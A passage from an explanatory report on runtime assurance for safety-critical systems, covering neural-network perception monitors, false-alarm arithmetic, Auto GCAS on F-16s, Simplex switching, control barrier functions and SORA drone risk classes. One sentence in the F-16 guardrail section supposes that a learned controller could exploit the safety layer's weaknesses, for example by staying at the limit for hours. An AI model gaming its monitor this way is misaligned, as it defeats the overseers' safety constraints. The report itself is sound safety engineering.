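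This comparison is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which isn't meant to predict errors. If an aircraft is outside the landing cone, rejecting the network's answer is correct even if that answer is right, because nobody has shown that the network is reliable there. Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the approach, and they concede that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

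### Why most alarms can be false

In the runway test, the network was wrong on one image in five. The conditions that a monitor watches for in service are usually much rarer, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose that one approach in 10,000 is outside the ODD, and that a monitor catches 95% of those but raises a false alarm on 1% of normal approaches. Out of a million approaches, 100 are outside the ODD, and the monitor catches 95 of them. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms, so about 99% of all alarms are false.

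The monitor is still informative, since an alarm raises the probability that the aircraft is outside its ODD from one in 10,000 to about one in 106. But for half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%.

These rates are for whole approaches, and a camera takes many images in each one. If a monitor wrongly rejected 1% of images and its errors were independent, an approach with 100 images would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive images look alike, so errors would tend to cluster and the real figure would be lower. A designer could also require several rejections in a row before raising an alarm, though this would slow the response.

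Whether about 105 false alarms for each real one are acceptable depends on the fallback. For a landing aircraft, it could be a go-around, in which the pilots break off the landing, climb away and try again. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is real, *H* the average harm that a go-around then prevents, and *G* the cost and risk of an unnecessary one. Going around is right when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

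With the figures above, *H* has to be more than 105 times *G*. A crash is far worse than 105 go-arounds, but few approaches outside the ODD would end in a crash. If one in 1,000 did, a crash would have to be at least 105,000 times as bad as an unnecessary go-around. An airport with 500 landings a day would have about five false alarms daily, and each go-around puts an aircraft back into the traffic around the airport. The original measures of Guerin and colleagues account for this by letting a wrong rejection reduce safety as well as availability.

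More false alarms are tolerable when the fallback disrupts the flight less. If the aircraft has another source of position data, it can ignore the camera for a few seconds and continue. The right response also depends on when the alarm comes. At 70 metres per second on a 3-degree path, an aircraft at the far end of the landing cone is about 290 metres up and has 80 seconds left. At the near end it is 8 metres up and has two seconds left. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) therefore recommends evaluating a monitor as part of the whole system. Engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous outcomes it prevents and its unnecessary interventions.

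### How engineers find the limits

Someone has to choose which quantities a monitor will check and what their limits are. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) describes a process for this from a German project on driverless prototypes. Safety engineers start from the requirements. For example, if the hazard is hitting someone on a crosswalk, they want to monitor the probability that the car fails to detect a pedestrian. Specialists in each function start from the ways they know it can fail.

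The car can't measure its own missed detections, because it has no record of the people it failed to detect. Engineers have to use substitutes, such as disagreement among several networks, or conditions that affect the car's perception, such as weather, time of day and speed. A limit on a substitute is useful only to the extent that the substitute predicts the real danger. Brightness and the other image properties in the runway experiment were also substitutes, and on the ordinary test images they predicted errors hardly better than chance.

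Experts may also not know how the conditions interact. The highest safe landing speed, for instance, can depend on wind and visibility together. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose deriving the ODD from records of conditions that belong to it. Each recorded condition *i* gets a function α_i that equals 1 at that condition and falls towards 0 with distance from it. For any new condition *x*, the method combines these functions into one score:

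α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*)).

If two recorded conditions each contribute 0.6 and all others are far away, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The new condition is inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers use held-back records to set the threshold so that it excludes no more than a chosen share of similar conditions. If they also have examples of conditions outside the ODD, the program narrows the functions near those examples until the examples score low.

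The smallest convex boundary around all the recorded points, an obvious alternative to the new method, also encloses any gaps between them. In a test where the team left out a region of conditions, the convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of the points from that region. The new method accepted 4%, and under 1% once it had examples of what to exclude.

The team also tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems whose true ODDs it knew, using 622,110 recorded states for one and 385,925 for the other. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with the threshold set to exclude 10% of conditions like those on record, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for the first system and 46% for the second, because the records didn't cover large parts of the ODD. Such a monitor would be cautious, but it would raise many false alarms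 when the aircraft entered valid regions missing from the records.

The main objection, which Christensen and colleagues raise themselves, is that their method omits valid conditions missing from the data and includes any recorded unsafe conditions that aren't labelled as unsafe. For example, an ODD derived from the full set of runway training images would have included the third of them that lay outside the landing cone.

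Excluding conditions that don't appear in the records is often safer than including them. An ODD derived from descents over flat ground would have excluded the crater rim that defeated ispace's altitude filter, but only if the records had included the size of steps in the terrain. No method can set a limit on a quantity that is missing from the data. If the parcel robot's logs contain speed and lighting but not grip, the derived ODD can't distinguish a wet floor from a dry one. Hazard analysis is still needed to choose what to record, and Christensen and colleagues present their method as a supplement to expert judgement.

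### Updating the risk during operation

*ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that continually estimates how likely an accident is, whereas a yes-or-no alarm gives the same warning for a slightly blurred camera as for one that produces no usable image. The system uses a bow-tie diagram, which engineers draw during the hazard analysis. The diagram shows threats on the left, possible consequences on the right, and the "top event", the point where control of the hazard is lost, in the middle. The lines between them pass through barriers, which are the safeguards that can stop a threat from becoming an accident.

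The main test system was a simulated car in a city. The threats were pedestrians crossing and vehicles in the car's path. The first barrier was a neural network that used cameras to steer the car and control its speed. If it failed, the car approached an obstacle too fast, which was the top event. The last barrier was radar-based automatic emergency braking. If that also failed, the consequence was a collision.

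Let *s* be the current state of the car and its surroundings, R(*t* | *s*) the rate at which threat *t* occurs in that state, and P(*b* | *s*) the probability that barrier *b* works. The rate of the top event is the sum over all threats, each multiplied by the probability that every barrier in its way fails:

R(top | *s*) = Σ_t R(*t* | *s*) × Π_b (1 − P(*b* | *s*)).

Multiplying the rate of the top event by the failure probabilities of the barriers after it gives the accident rate λ. The chance of at least one accident within a time τ is then 1 − e^(−λτ).

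In an invented example, the car meets 1.5 obstacles a minute. In good conditions the network handles 95% of them, and emergency braking handles 90% of the rest, so the collision rate is 1.5 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0075 a minute. If dirt covers a camera and heavy rain disturbs the radar, those figures might fall to 60% and 70%, which would raise the rate to 1.5 × 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.18 a minute. The chance of a collision in the next minute would then rise from 0.7% to 16%, and the car can stop if this chance exceeds a limit set in advance.

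During the drive, *s* comes from detectors for blurred or covered cameras, a training-data monitor, the rainfall and the state of the radar. The researchers estimated the probabilities by simulating one threat at a time in varying conditions and counting how often each barrier failed. They used 300 simulated scenarios for the network's response to vehicles. A follow-up paper, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022), describes storing such probabilities in tables for the system to look up as it runs.

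Hartsell and colleagues compared the estimates with the results of 608 simulated scenes, in which collisions averaged 0.829 a minute. Estimated and actual collisions rose together, though the system tended to overestimate once its estimate exceeded one collision a minute. The updated estimates also fitted the results better than a constant rate of 0.829, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of that ratio, which is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion. This is very strong evidence that the estimates contain useful information, although each scene's outcome was on average only about 5% more probable under the updated estimates than under the constant rate.

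The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each cycle of the car's software from 0.02 to 0.22 seconds, which adds 2 metres to the stopping distance at 10 metres per second. In a second test, on a simulated underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline, the estimated chance of collision rose to 25% when a thruster weakened, then fell to 15% after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. The researchers had not yet checked those estimates against actual collisions.

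The crash rate of a car that crashes almost once a minute is easy to measure, but a roadworthy car fails too rarely for that. The method estimates a barrier's failure probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *k* failures in *n* trials, so 300 trials without a failure give an estimate of 1 in 302. Showing that a barrier fails only once in a million times would take about a million simulated trials, unless the trials could be concentrated on dangerous conditions, as Hartsell and colleagues suggest for future work. The formula also assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known, so the true risk is higher than the estimate if something that no monitor measures weakens both the camera and the radar. The diagram can't include threats that nobody thought of.

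### A second way of seeing

When the estimated risk is high, the vehicle can stop or switch to a simpler backup controller, as in the aircraft system described in the next section. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) adds a backup for perception, so that a car can still detect obstacles when its neural networks become unreliable. The backup groups lidar points into clusters and applies fixed geometric rules, treating rectangles of a certain size as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians.

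Two monitors control the arrangement. One compares the objects that several neural networks detect in the area the car needs to keep clear, which grows with its speed. The hazard analysis sets how much the networks' results may differ, and the car ignores any network that disagrees with the majority. The other monitor switches the car to the geometric rules when it detects a scene unlike the training data. Staff in a control centre can step in if the car can't resolve a problem, and the car records every alarm so that engineers can retrain the networks on the scenes that caused problems.

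The researchers tested the monitors on a Volkswagen in a car park. In one test, they stuck a poster of a car on a box. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network recognised no vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. The monitor could not identify which network was wrong, because two networks cannot form a majority when they disagree. In the other test, a person lay on the ground in front of the car, much as in the Cruise crash. The monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture and the car stopped. After retraining on the recording, the network recognised the person and the alarm no longer sounded.

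That result shows the network learned this scene, but not that it would recognise someone lying in another position or in the dark. Retraining also removed the alarm that had stopped the car, so the person's safety now depended on the ordinary driving software. Aslam and colleagues describe the tests as qualitative and give no error rates. They hadn't yet tested the switch to the geometric rules, which would keep the car moving safely when its networks fail.

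### When the monitor fails along with the network

All these designs depend on the monitor working when the network fails. In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues tested this by degrading the runway images with fog, noise, brightness changes and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. They left out the ODD monitor because the aircraft's recorded position was unchanged, so that monitor would have detected nothing.

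| Images | Network wrong | Errors caught by training-data monitor | Errors caught by model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 8.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% |

(All figures are shares of all images.)

With heavy noise, the network was wrong on four images in five. The model monitor rejected only 6% of these wrong answers but 46% of the right ones, so its alarms were worse than random. One likely reason is that the monitor examines only what the network has detected. If noise hides the runway completely, the network detects nothing, and the monitor has nothing to check.

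The training-data monitor caught every error in heavy noise, but only because it rejected every image. Rejecting everything is reasonable if such noise is rare and the aircraft has another way to navigate. This monitor also failed on frosted blur. Medium blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, yet the monitor rejected about 19% of the images, the same share as for clear images. The blur probably changed brightness and the other three properties too little to push them outside their limits. Even together, the two monitors missed more than 70% of the errors.

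Better monitors may narrow this gap. Valentin and colleagues separated a landing network's internal features into those that track the runway, such as its edges and markings, and those that reflect haze or colour. Their monitor rejects an image when the network detects too few useful features. Given one acceptable and one unacceptable image, it ranked them correctly 96% of the time on an artificial dataset. But the monitor relies on the internal features of the network it is meant to check. If noise can make those features resemble a runway, it could mislead both the network and the monitor.

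An earlier system checks the network's output instead. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect faulty signals. The network locates several points on the runway, and the software rejects the result if they don't fit together geometrically. This catches a single badly placed point but could miss an error that shifts all the points by the same amount, because the shape would still match a runway seen from a slightly different position. Comparing the camera's position estimate with a satellite position would catch a large shift, but the aircraft would then need a rule for which to trust.

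## Automatic ground collision avoidance: enforcing a few rules in flight

Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried a system that takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then hands it back. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the system, called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It checks only whether the aircraft can still miss the ground. It does not evaluate the pilot's decisions, whereas the runway monitors described above are meant to detect whether a neural network is right.

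*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 *g* (nine times the force of gravity). The aircraft went into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 (about 5,200 to 2,400 metres) in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded "altitude" and then "pull up", and an instructor in another aircraft shouted over the radio. As the instructor called for the third time, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

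Warnings alone had left the problem of ground collisions largely unsolved because they work only if the pilot can respond. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, which describes the joint development programme, argues that any further large drop in accidents requires a system that automatically flies the aircraft out of danger.

### Taking control at the last moment

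While the pilot flies, the software keeps repeating the same steps:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5 *g* pull-up.
2. It looks up the height of the ground under that path in a stored terrain map and adds a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the buffered terrain, the pilot keeps control. If the path touches it, the recovery starts.
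4. The system holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft will clear the terrain, then returns control.

The system tests the recovery path rather than the current one, so an aircraft may point straight at a mountain as long as it can still turn away in time. How late that is can be estimated. If an aircraft dives at an angle γ and a constant speed *V* and pulls *n* times the force of gravity, its path bends upwards at a rate of *g*(*n* − cos γ)/*V* while it descends at *V* sin γ. Dividing one by the other and integrating gives the height lost in the pull-up:

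height lost = (*V*²/*g*) × ln((*n* − cos γ)/(*n* − 1)).

The next table applies this to an aircraft at 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) that needs one second to roll upright. The figures are illustrative and leave out the buffer and the delay before the pull reaches 5 *g*.

| Dive angle | Lost in the roll | Lost in the pull-up | Total | Descent in a further 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
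| 10° | 35 m | 15 m | 50 m | 52 m |
| 30° | 100 m | 134 m | 234 m | 150 m |
| 60° | 173 m | 480 m | 653 m | 260 m |

A fixed minimum altitude would be a much cruder rule, because it would have to be above 650 metres to cover the 60-degree dive and would then interrupt every low-level flight.

Fighters need only one manoeuvre because they climb so well. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's introduction to an open-source version, explains that slower, less powerful aircraft need at least three: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a popular rule for such designs is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works, then start it just before it would stop working.

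### Why preventing collisions comes third

The developers ranked three requirements, from highest to lowest priority: do no harm, do not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions. When two requirements conflict, the system follows the higher-ranked one, so preventing collisions comes last even though it is the system's purpose.

If the attitude sensors fail in a dive, the third requirement still calls for a pull-up, but the software could mistake an inverted aircraft for an upright one and pull towards the ground. The first requirement takes priority, so the system switches itself off whenever a subsystem it needs has failed. For the same reason, it does not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when the angle of attack is too high for a safe manoeuvre.

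The second requirement resolves other conflicts. An aircraft coming in to land is on course to meet the ground, but the system must not activate. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose between a normal mode and one with smaller buffers for low flying. The requirements are strictly ranked, like those in rulebooks for driverless cars, except that here the lowest-ranked requirement, avoiding ground collisions, is the system's purpose.

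The ranking reduces protection only slightly if failures are rare. If a necessary sensor is out of order for one flying hour in 1,000, switching the system off during those hours loses about a thousandth of its protection, assuming sensor failures and dives are unrelated. They may be related, since a failed instrument can disorient the pilot.

Switching off the protection is a good fallback only because a pilot is flying the aircraft and is nearly always conscious. ispace's lunar lander had nobody on board to take over when its software rejected the rangefinder's readings. If a neural network flies the aircraft, switching off the protection leaves an unverified controller in charge, so engineers can't simply copy the F-16's order of requirements.

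### The hazard and the 1.5-second limit

Risk assessment first identified which hazard justified a dedicated system. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that crashes in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* reports that an analysis helped persuade the Air Force by estimating that each dollar spent on the system would preserve $65 worth of aircraft.

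The developers then had to decide how many unnecessary activations pilots would tolerate. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. They rated its timing and their own anxiety. The researchers measured the "time available", which is the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An activation with less time left counts as nuisance-free because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

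This delay also makes the alarm more reliable. If the aircraft is still diving after an alert pilot would have acted, that is strong evidence that something is wrong with the pilot. The monitors in the runway experiment had no comparable evidence.

One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Suppose one design prevents 99% of ground collisions when it is on, but annoys pilots so they switch it off for a fifth of their flying. A second design prevents only 95% but is off 1% of the time. If the danger is the same throughout, the first prevents 79% of collisions overall and the second 94%. So putting "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions" can save more lives. The balance is different for lift doors, which Hobbs and colleagues mention. An unnecessary reopening takes a few seconds, but a door that fails to detect someone may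 hurt them, so engineers should accept many false alarms.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes 11 aircraft but 15 people. Deciding what counts as a save also takes some judgement. The student over Arizona regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself, and nobody can know whether he would have woken in time without the system.

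The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in such crashes. The saves are consistent with that figure but too few to confirm it. FAA VAIL Project reports that no F-16 had flown into the ground in the more than eight years since the system was installed. Even if that is right, 12 successes without a failure would show only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 22%. Airman Magazine reports that flight tests included 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. By the rule of three, that lowers the upper bound to about 0.2%, but only for the conditions the testers chose.

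The main gap in the record is aircraft without the system. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) reports that a Taiwanese F-16V without it crashed into the sea on 6 January 2026. Taiwan had asked for the system years earlier, but its F-16s have analogue flight controls, and adapting a digital system to them took much longer than fitting it to newer aircraft. A month before the crash, another Taiwanese pilot had blacked out and fallen from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before a colleague's radio calls woke him. But a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS gets its data from the mission computer and can't act if that computer has failed.

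Auto GCAS also does not protect against collisions with other aircraft. Its developers have built a combined system for both ground and midair collisions, but the Air Force Research Laboratory reported that an unsolved problem with the data link between aircraft was delaying it. The US Navy is to begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

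### Clearing the ground, whatever the cause

The rule that triggers a recovery refers to clearance from the ground, not to the pilot, so it covers every cause that leads to the same dive, including blackouts, disorientation and distraction. Writing a separate requirement for each cause would have missed any that nobody thought of, such as a laser that dazzles the pilot, and each requirement would have needed its own detector, which could have failed in its own way. The wheel monitor that finally stopped Cruise's robotaxi also worked because it didn't depend on a particular cause.

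The rule still rests on assumptions, but they concern the aircraft and the ground instead of the reasons for the dive.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The terrain map is accurate | The path clears the mapped ground but not the real ground | Buffers and a minimum map quality |
| The position and attitude are right | The software checks the wrong terrain or pulls the wrong way | Integrity checks that switch the system off |
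| The controls respond normally | The aircraft sinks below the predicted path | Switch-off after a detected failure |
| The aircraft is fast enough | The wings can't produce the planned pull | No activation, and a message to the pilot |

The last assumption matters because a wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed. If the wings can produce at most 5 *g* at 200 metres per second, they can produce at most 1.25 *g* at 100, which is barely enough to level out. The specification guarantees a recovery when the assumptions hold and no interference when the checks detect that they don't. It doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will miss the ground, because three of the four safeguards consist of not acting.

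Ground collision is unusually easy to handle in this respect because terrain hardly moves, so engineers can map it years in advance. A robotaxi has to find each pedestrian with its own sensors. A rule such as "never hit a person" also refers to the outcome, but Uber's software in Tempe shows that such a rule helps little if the system fails to detect what it must avoid.

### The Simplex architecture and its switching rule

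Auto GCAS is an example of run-time assurance. In the classic version, the Simplex architecture, a monitor switches control of the machine between the main controller and a simple, verified backup. The main controller can be a person, an autopilot or a neural network, and the monitor does not depend on how it works.

The switching rule depends on the difference between an allowed state and a safe one. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but it can't avoid hitting it. A state is safe only if the backup can start there and, without breaking any rule, reach a condition it can maintain indefinitely. That condition may be standing still for a car, or flying in a level circle for a fixed-wing aircraft.

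At each check, the monitor works out where the main controller's next command would lead. It lets the command through if that state is safe, and otherwise the backup takes over while the current state is still safe. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and has a monitor that checks it every tenth of a second. The car needs 10 metres to stop and travels 1 metre between checks. At 11.5 metres from the wall, it will be 10.5 metres away at the next check, so the main controller may continue. At 10.5 metres, it would be 9.5 metres away at the next check, which is too close to stop, so the backup brakes immediately. As long as the car starts in a safe state and the model is right, the car never enters an unsafe state.

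The switch also needs a rule for when to return control to the main controller. If it did so as soon as the danger eased, and the main controller kept making the same mistake, control could alternate between the two systems. Auto GCAS therefore holds its manoeuvre until the flight path is clear.

This arrangement greatly reduces verification work. Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and the backup, but they can change the main controller without repeating that work. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) therefore considers run-time assurance the most likely near-term route to certifying neural-network controllers. It describes the standard practice ASTM F3269, which it cites in the 2021 edition, as the first set of certification recommendations for the approach. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the main controller must still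 be somewhat trustworthy, because a bad one could trigger the backup so often that the aircraft would avoid the ground but never complete its task.

### Control barrier functions

A switch intervenes abruptly. A smoother alternative restricts the main controller more and more as the limit approaches. Engineers define a function *h* of the system's state that is positive when there is room to spare and zero at the edge of the safe region. They then accept only commands for which

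d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

The constant α determines how fast the system may use up its margin. If the condition always holds, *h* stays at or above the exponential decay *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), which approaches zero but never crosses it. A function with this property is called a control barrier function.

For the car heading for a wall, let *d* be the distance, *v* the speed, *b* the available braking and *u* the commanded acceleration. A suitable function is the distance left over after a full stop, *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*b*. Its rate of change is −*v*(1 + *u*/*b*), so the condition becomes

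*u* ≤ *b*(α*h*/*v* − 1).

With *v* = 10 m/s, *b* = 5 m/s² and α = 0.5 per second, the limits are:

| Distance to the wall | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² |
| 30 m | 20 m | 0 (may hold its speed) |
| 20 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) |

The driver notices no restriction at 50 metres, then feels it tighten as the car gets closer to the wall. With α = 2, the car could hold its speed until 15 metres from the wall. A larger α means fewer early interventions but harsher late ones. The 1.5-second limit in Auto GCAS involves the same trade-off.

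When a controller issues separate commands, such as "accelerate" or "cruise", an enforcement layer can edit them individually. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026) simulated a car whose faulty cruise control would have brought it within 10 metres of the car ahead. Their enforcement layer delayed the first command to accelerate by 0.29 seconds, inserted a command to cruise at 5.22 seconds, suppressed another command to accelerate at 9 seconds and inserted a command to decelerate at about 10.67 seconds. The gap stayed above 10 metres.

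### Fourteen tests on a modified F-16

In September 2024, a safety layer based on barrier functions flew on a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. The limits covered the g-force on the aircraft (0.2 to 4 *g*), its altitude (18,700 to 22,700 feet) and a boundary in the air that it must not cross.

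The layer continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and calculates the smallest margin *h* along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, with λ = e^(−β*h*),

where β sets how sharply the backup's share rises near a limit. With plenty of margin, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. At the limit, λ is 1 and only the backup counts. If λ is 0.25, the pilot requests 0 *g* and the backup 2 *g*, the aircraft receives a command for 0.5 *g*.

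The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and never crossed the boundary in any of the tests that Singletary and colleagues show, including a ten-minute one in which the pilot tried repeatedly. It slightly exceeded the limit on *g*. The team had enforced that limit only by capping the command, assuming the aircraft would follow it without overshooting, but the real controls behaved in a more complicated way. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, because control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup. A stronger backup would have reduced this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep more authority.

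These flights show that the method works on a fast, full-sized aircraft against a determined human opponent. Fourteen tests are too few to estimate a failure rate, and nobody tested the layer with a learned controller, although the aircraft can fly under one. The layer would perform the same calculation, but a neural network might exploit its weaknesses in ways that a test pilot would not, for example by staying at the limit for hours.

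*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) describes groups of simulated F-16s whose backup controller came from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones that has a neural-network version. Each aircraft ran the system against every other aircraft and followed the advice for the nearest one. Neither the main controller nor the backup was correct in every situation, so the architecture checks the backup's complete sequence of commands on a model of the aircraft and accepts it only if it would keep the aircraft safe indefinitely. If a new sequence fails, the aircraft continues with the last one that passed. The simulated aircraft stayed apart, which is some evidence that even a learned backup can be usable if something simpler checks its plans. But errors in the model can make the check wrong, and a simulation that uses the same model can't reveal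 them.

### When no safe backup exists

The approach assumes that a safe action is always available. At 600 metres above the ground, the aircraft in the 60-degree dive has none, because it needs 653 metres to pull out. A car boxed in on a highway may have none either.

The switching rule is meant to prevent such situations by acting before the last safe option disappears. That works for a dive, because the aircraft approaches the limit gradually and along a path the monitor can predict. It works less well when conditions change suddenly. An engine failure can take an aircraft out of the safe region at once, and another driver's swerve can do the same to a car. Engineers can allow for such events by keeping larger margins, but if the margins are too large, the machine can no longer do its job.

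Each added rule makes it harder to find one backup manoeuvre that satisfies them all. The level turn in the 2024 tests could satisfy both the altitude limits and the boundary, but a pull-up away from the ground could lead into an aircraft above. A separate system for avoiding mid-air collisions has nine manoeuvres to choose from. The difficulty of finding a shared backup is a practical reason for risk assessment to select only a few properties for the verified layer, and to leave comfort, efficiency and rules that are less dangerous to break to the main controller.

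### When the model is wrong

Like the proof for following distance, this guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, including the model of the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues propose models that allow for a range of behaviour, so that the layer checks every path the aircraft might follow. Singletary and colleagues cite theory and robot experiments in which layers built on very simple models still kept complex machines safe. Their own model treats the aircraft as a point and leaves out wind, yet the aircraft stayed within its altitude and boundary limits. It did exceed its *g* limit, which shows that modelling errors can matter. Adding a margin to that limit or using a better model of the controls may help.

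Safety margins conflict with the requirement not to interfere. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) treats a recovery as nuisance-free only if at least one control reaches its limit before the aircraft is closest to the ground. Such a recovery leaves little room for the aircraft to perform worse than expected.

In the example of the 60-degree dive, an aircraft that can pull only 3 *g* needs 1,083 metres to recover, 430 metres more than one that can pull 5 *g*. A 430-metre buffer would make the system intervene about 2.5 seconds earlier on every steep dive by a healthy aircraft, well outside the 1.5-second limit. Updating the predicted manoeuvre when the aircraft's performance changes is a better remedy, and it is fairly easy because the software calculates the path during flight. But this works only if the aircraft can detect the damage. Otherwise, the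 developers have to choose between a larger buffer, which causes more unnecessary pull-ups, and a remaining risk of hitting the ground.

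## Drones over people: how a risk assessment sets the limits on a flight that goes astray

Auto GCAS can steer a diving F-16 clear of the ground because the aircraft can usually still fly. A delivery drone often can't stay in the air after a motor fails, and the harm then depends on who is underneath. So before regulators let drones fly over people, they want to know how often the operator might lose control and where the drone could come down.

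The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a widely used method for working this out. It comes from JARUS (Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems), a group of aviation regulators that works with industry. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out version 2.5, dated 13 May 2024. In *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepted that version as a way to comply with EU drone rules. Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5* (2025) dates the European text to 29 September 2025 and allowed new Norwegian applications under version 2.0 until 31 March 2026.

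SORA covers flights that are too risky for the general rules on small drones but not risky enough to need a certified aircraft. It counts only deaths among people not involved in the flight. The target on the ground is less than one death per million flight hours. The target in the air is less than one collision with a crewed aircraft per 10 million flight hours where pilots mostly look out for one another, and less than one per billion flight hours where controllers keep aircraft apart. JARUS chose these figures so that drones would endanger bystanders no more than crewed aviation does.

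### From a flight plan to an assurance level

Suppose a company wants to survey farms and villages with a drone that is 2.5 metres across and can reach 30 metres per second. The company first marks out where the drone will fly. In normal operation the drone stays inside the "flight geography". If it enters the surrounding "contingency volume", the crew has to bring it back. The two together form the operational volume. A buffer on the ground surrounds this volume, and a drone that leaves the volume should come down within the buffer. In the simplest version, the buffer's width equals the drone's flying height. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, and the drone might crash there if it flies away.

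The company then looks up the ground risk class using the drone's size, its top speed, and the highest population density anywhere in the volume or the buffer.

| People per km² | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground (no bystanders) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
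| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | not covered | not covered | not covered |

The densest village has 400 people per km², which puts the survey drone in class 5. Mitigations can lower the class, and each step down represents roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. Roofs that shelter people lower it by one or two classes, as does flying when or where fewer people are about. Softening the impact, for instance with a parachute, also lowers it by one or two, and watching the ground during the flight lowers it by one. If the company flies only when few people are outdoors and can prove it, class 5 might become 4. A flight with a final class above 7 is outside SORA.

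The air risk has four classes, from *a*, where crewed aircraft hardly ever fly, to *d*, where the drone is most likely to meet one. Operators can lower this class too by restricting where and when they fly. They must then show how the crew or the drone will detect and avoid the remaining traffic.

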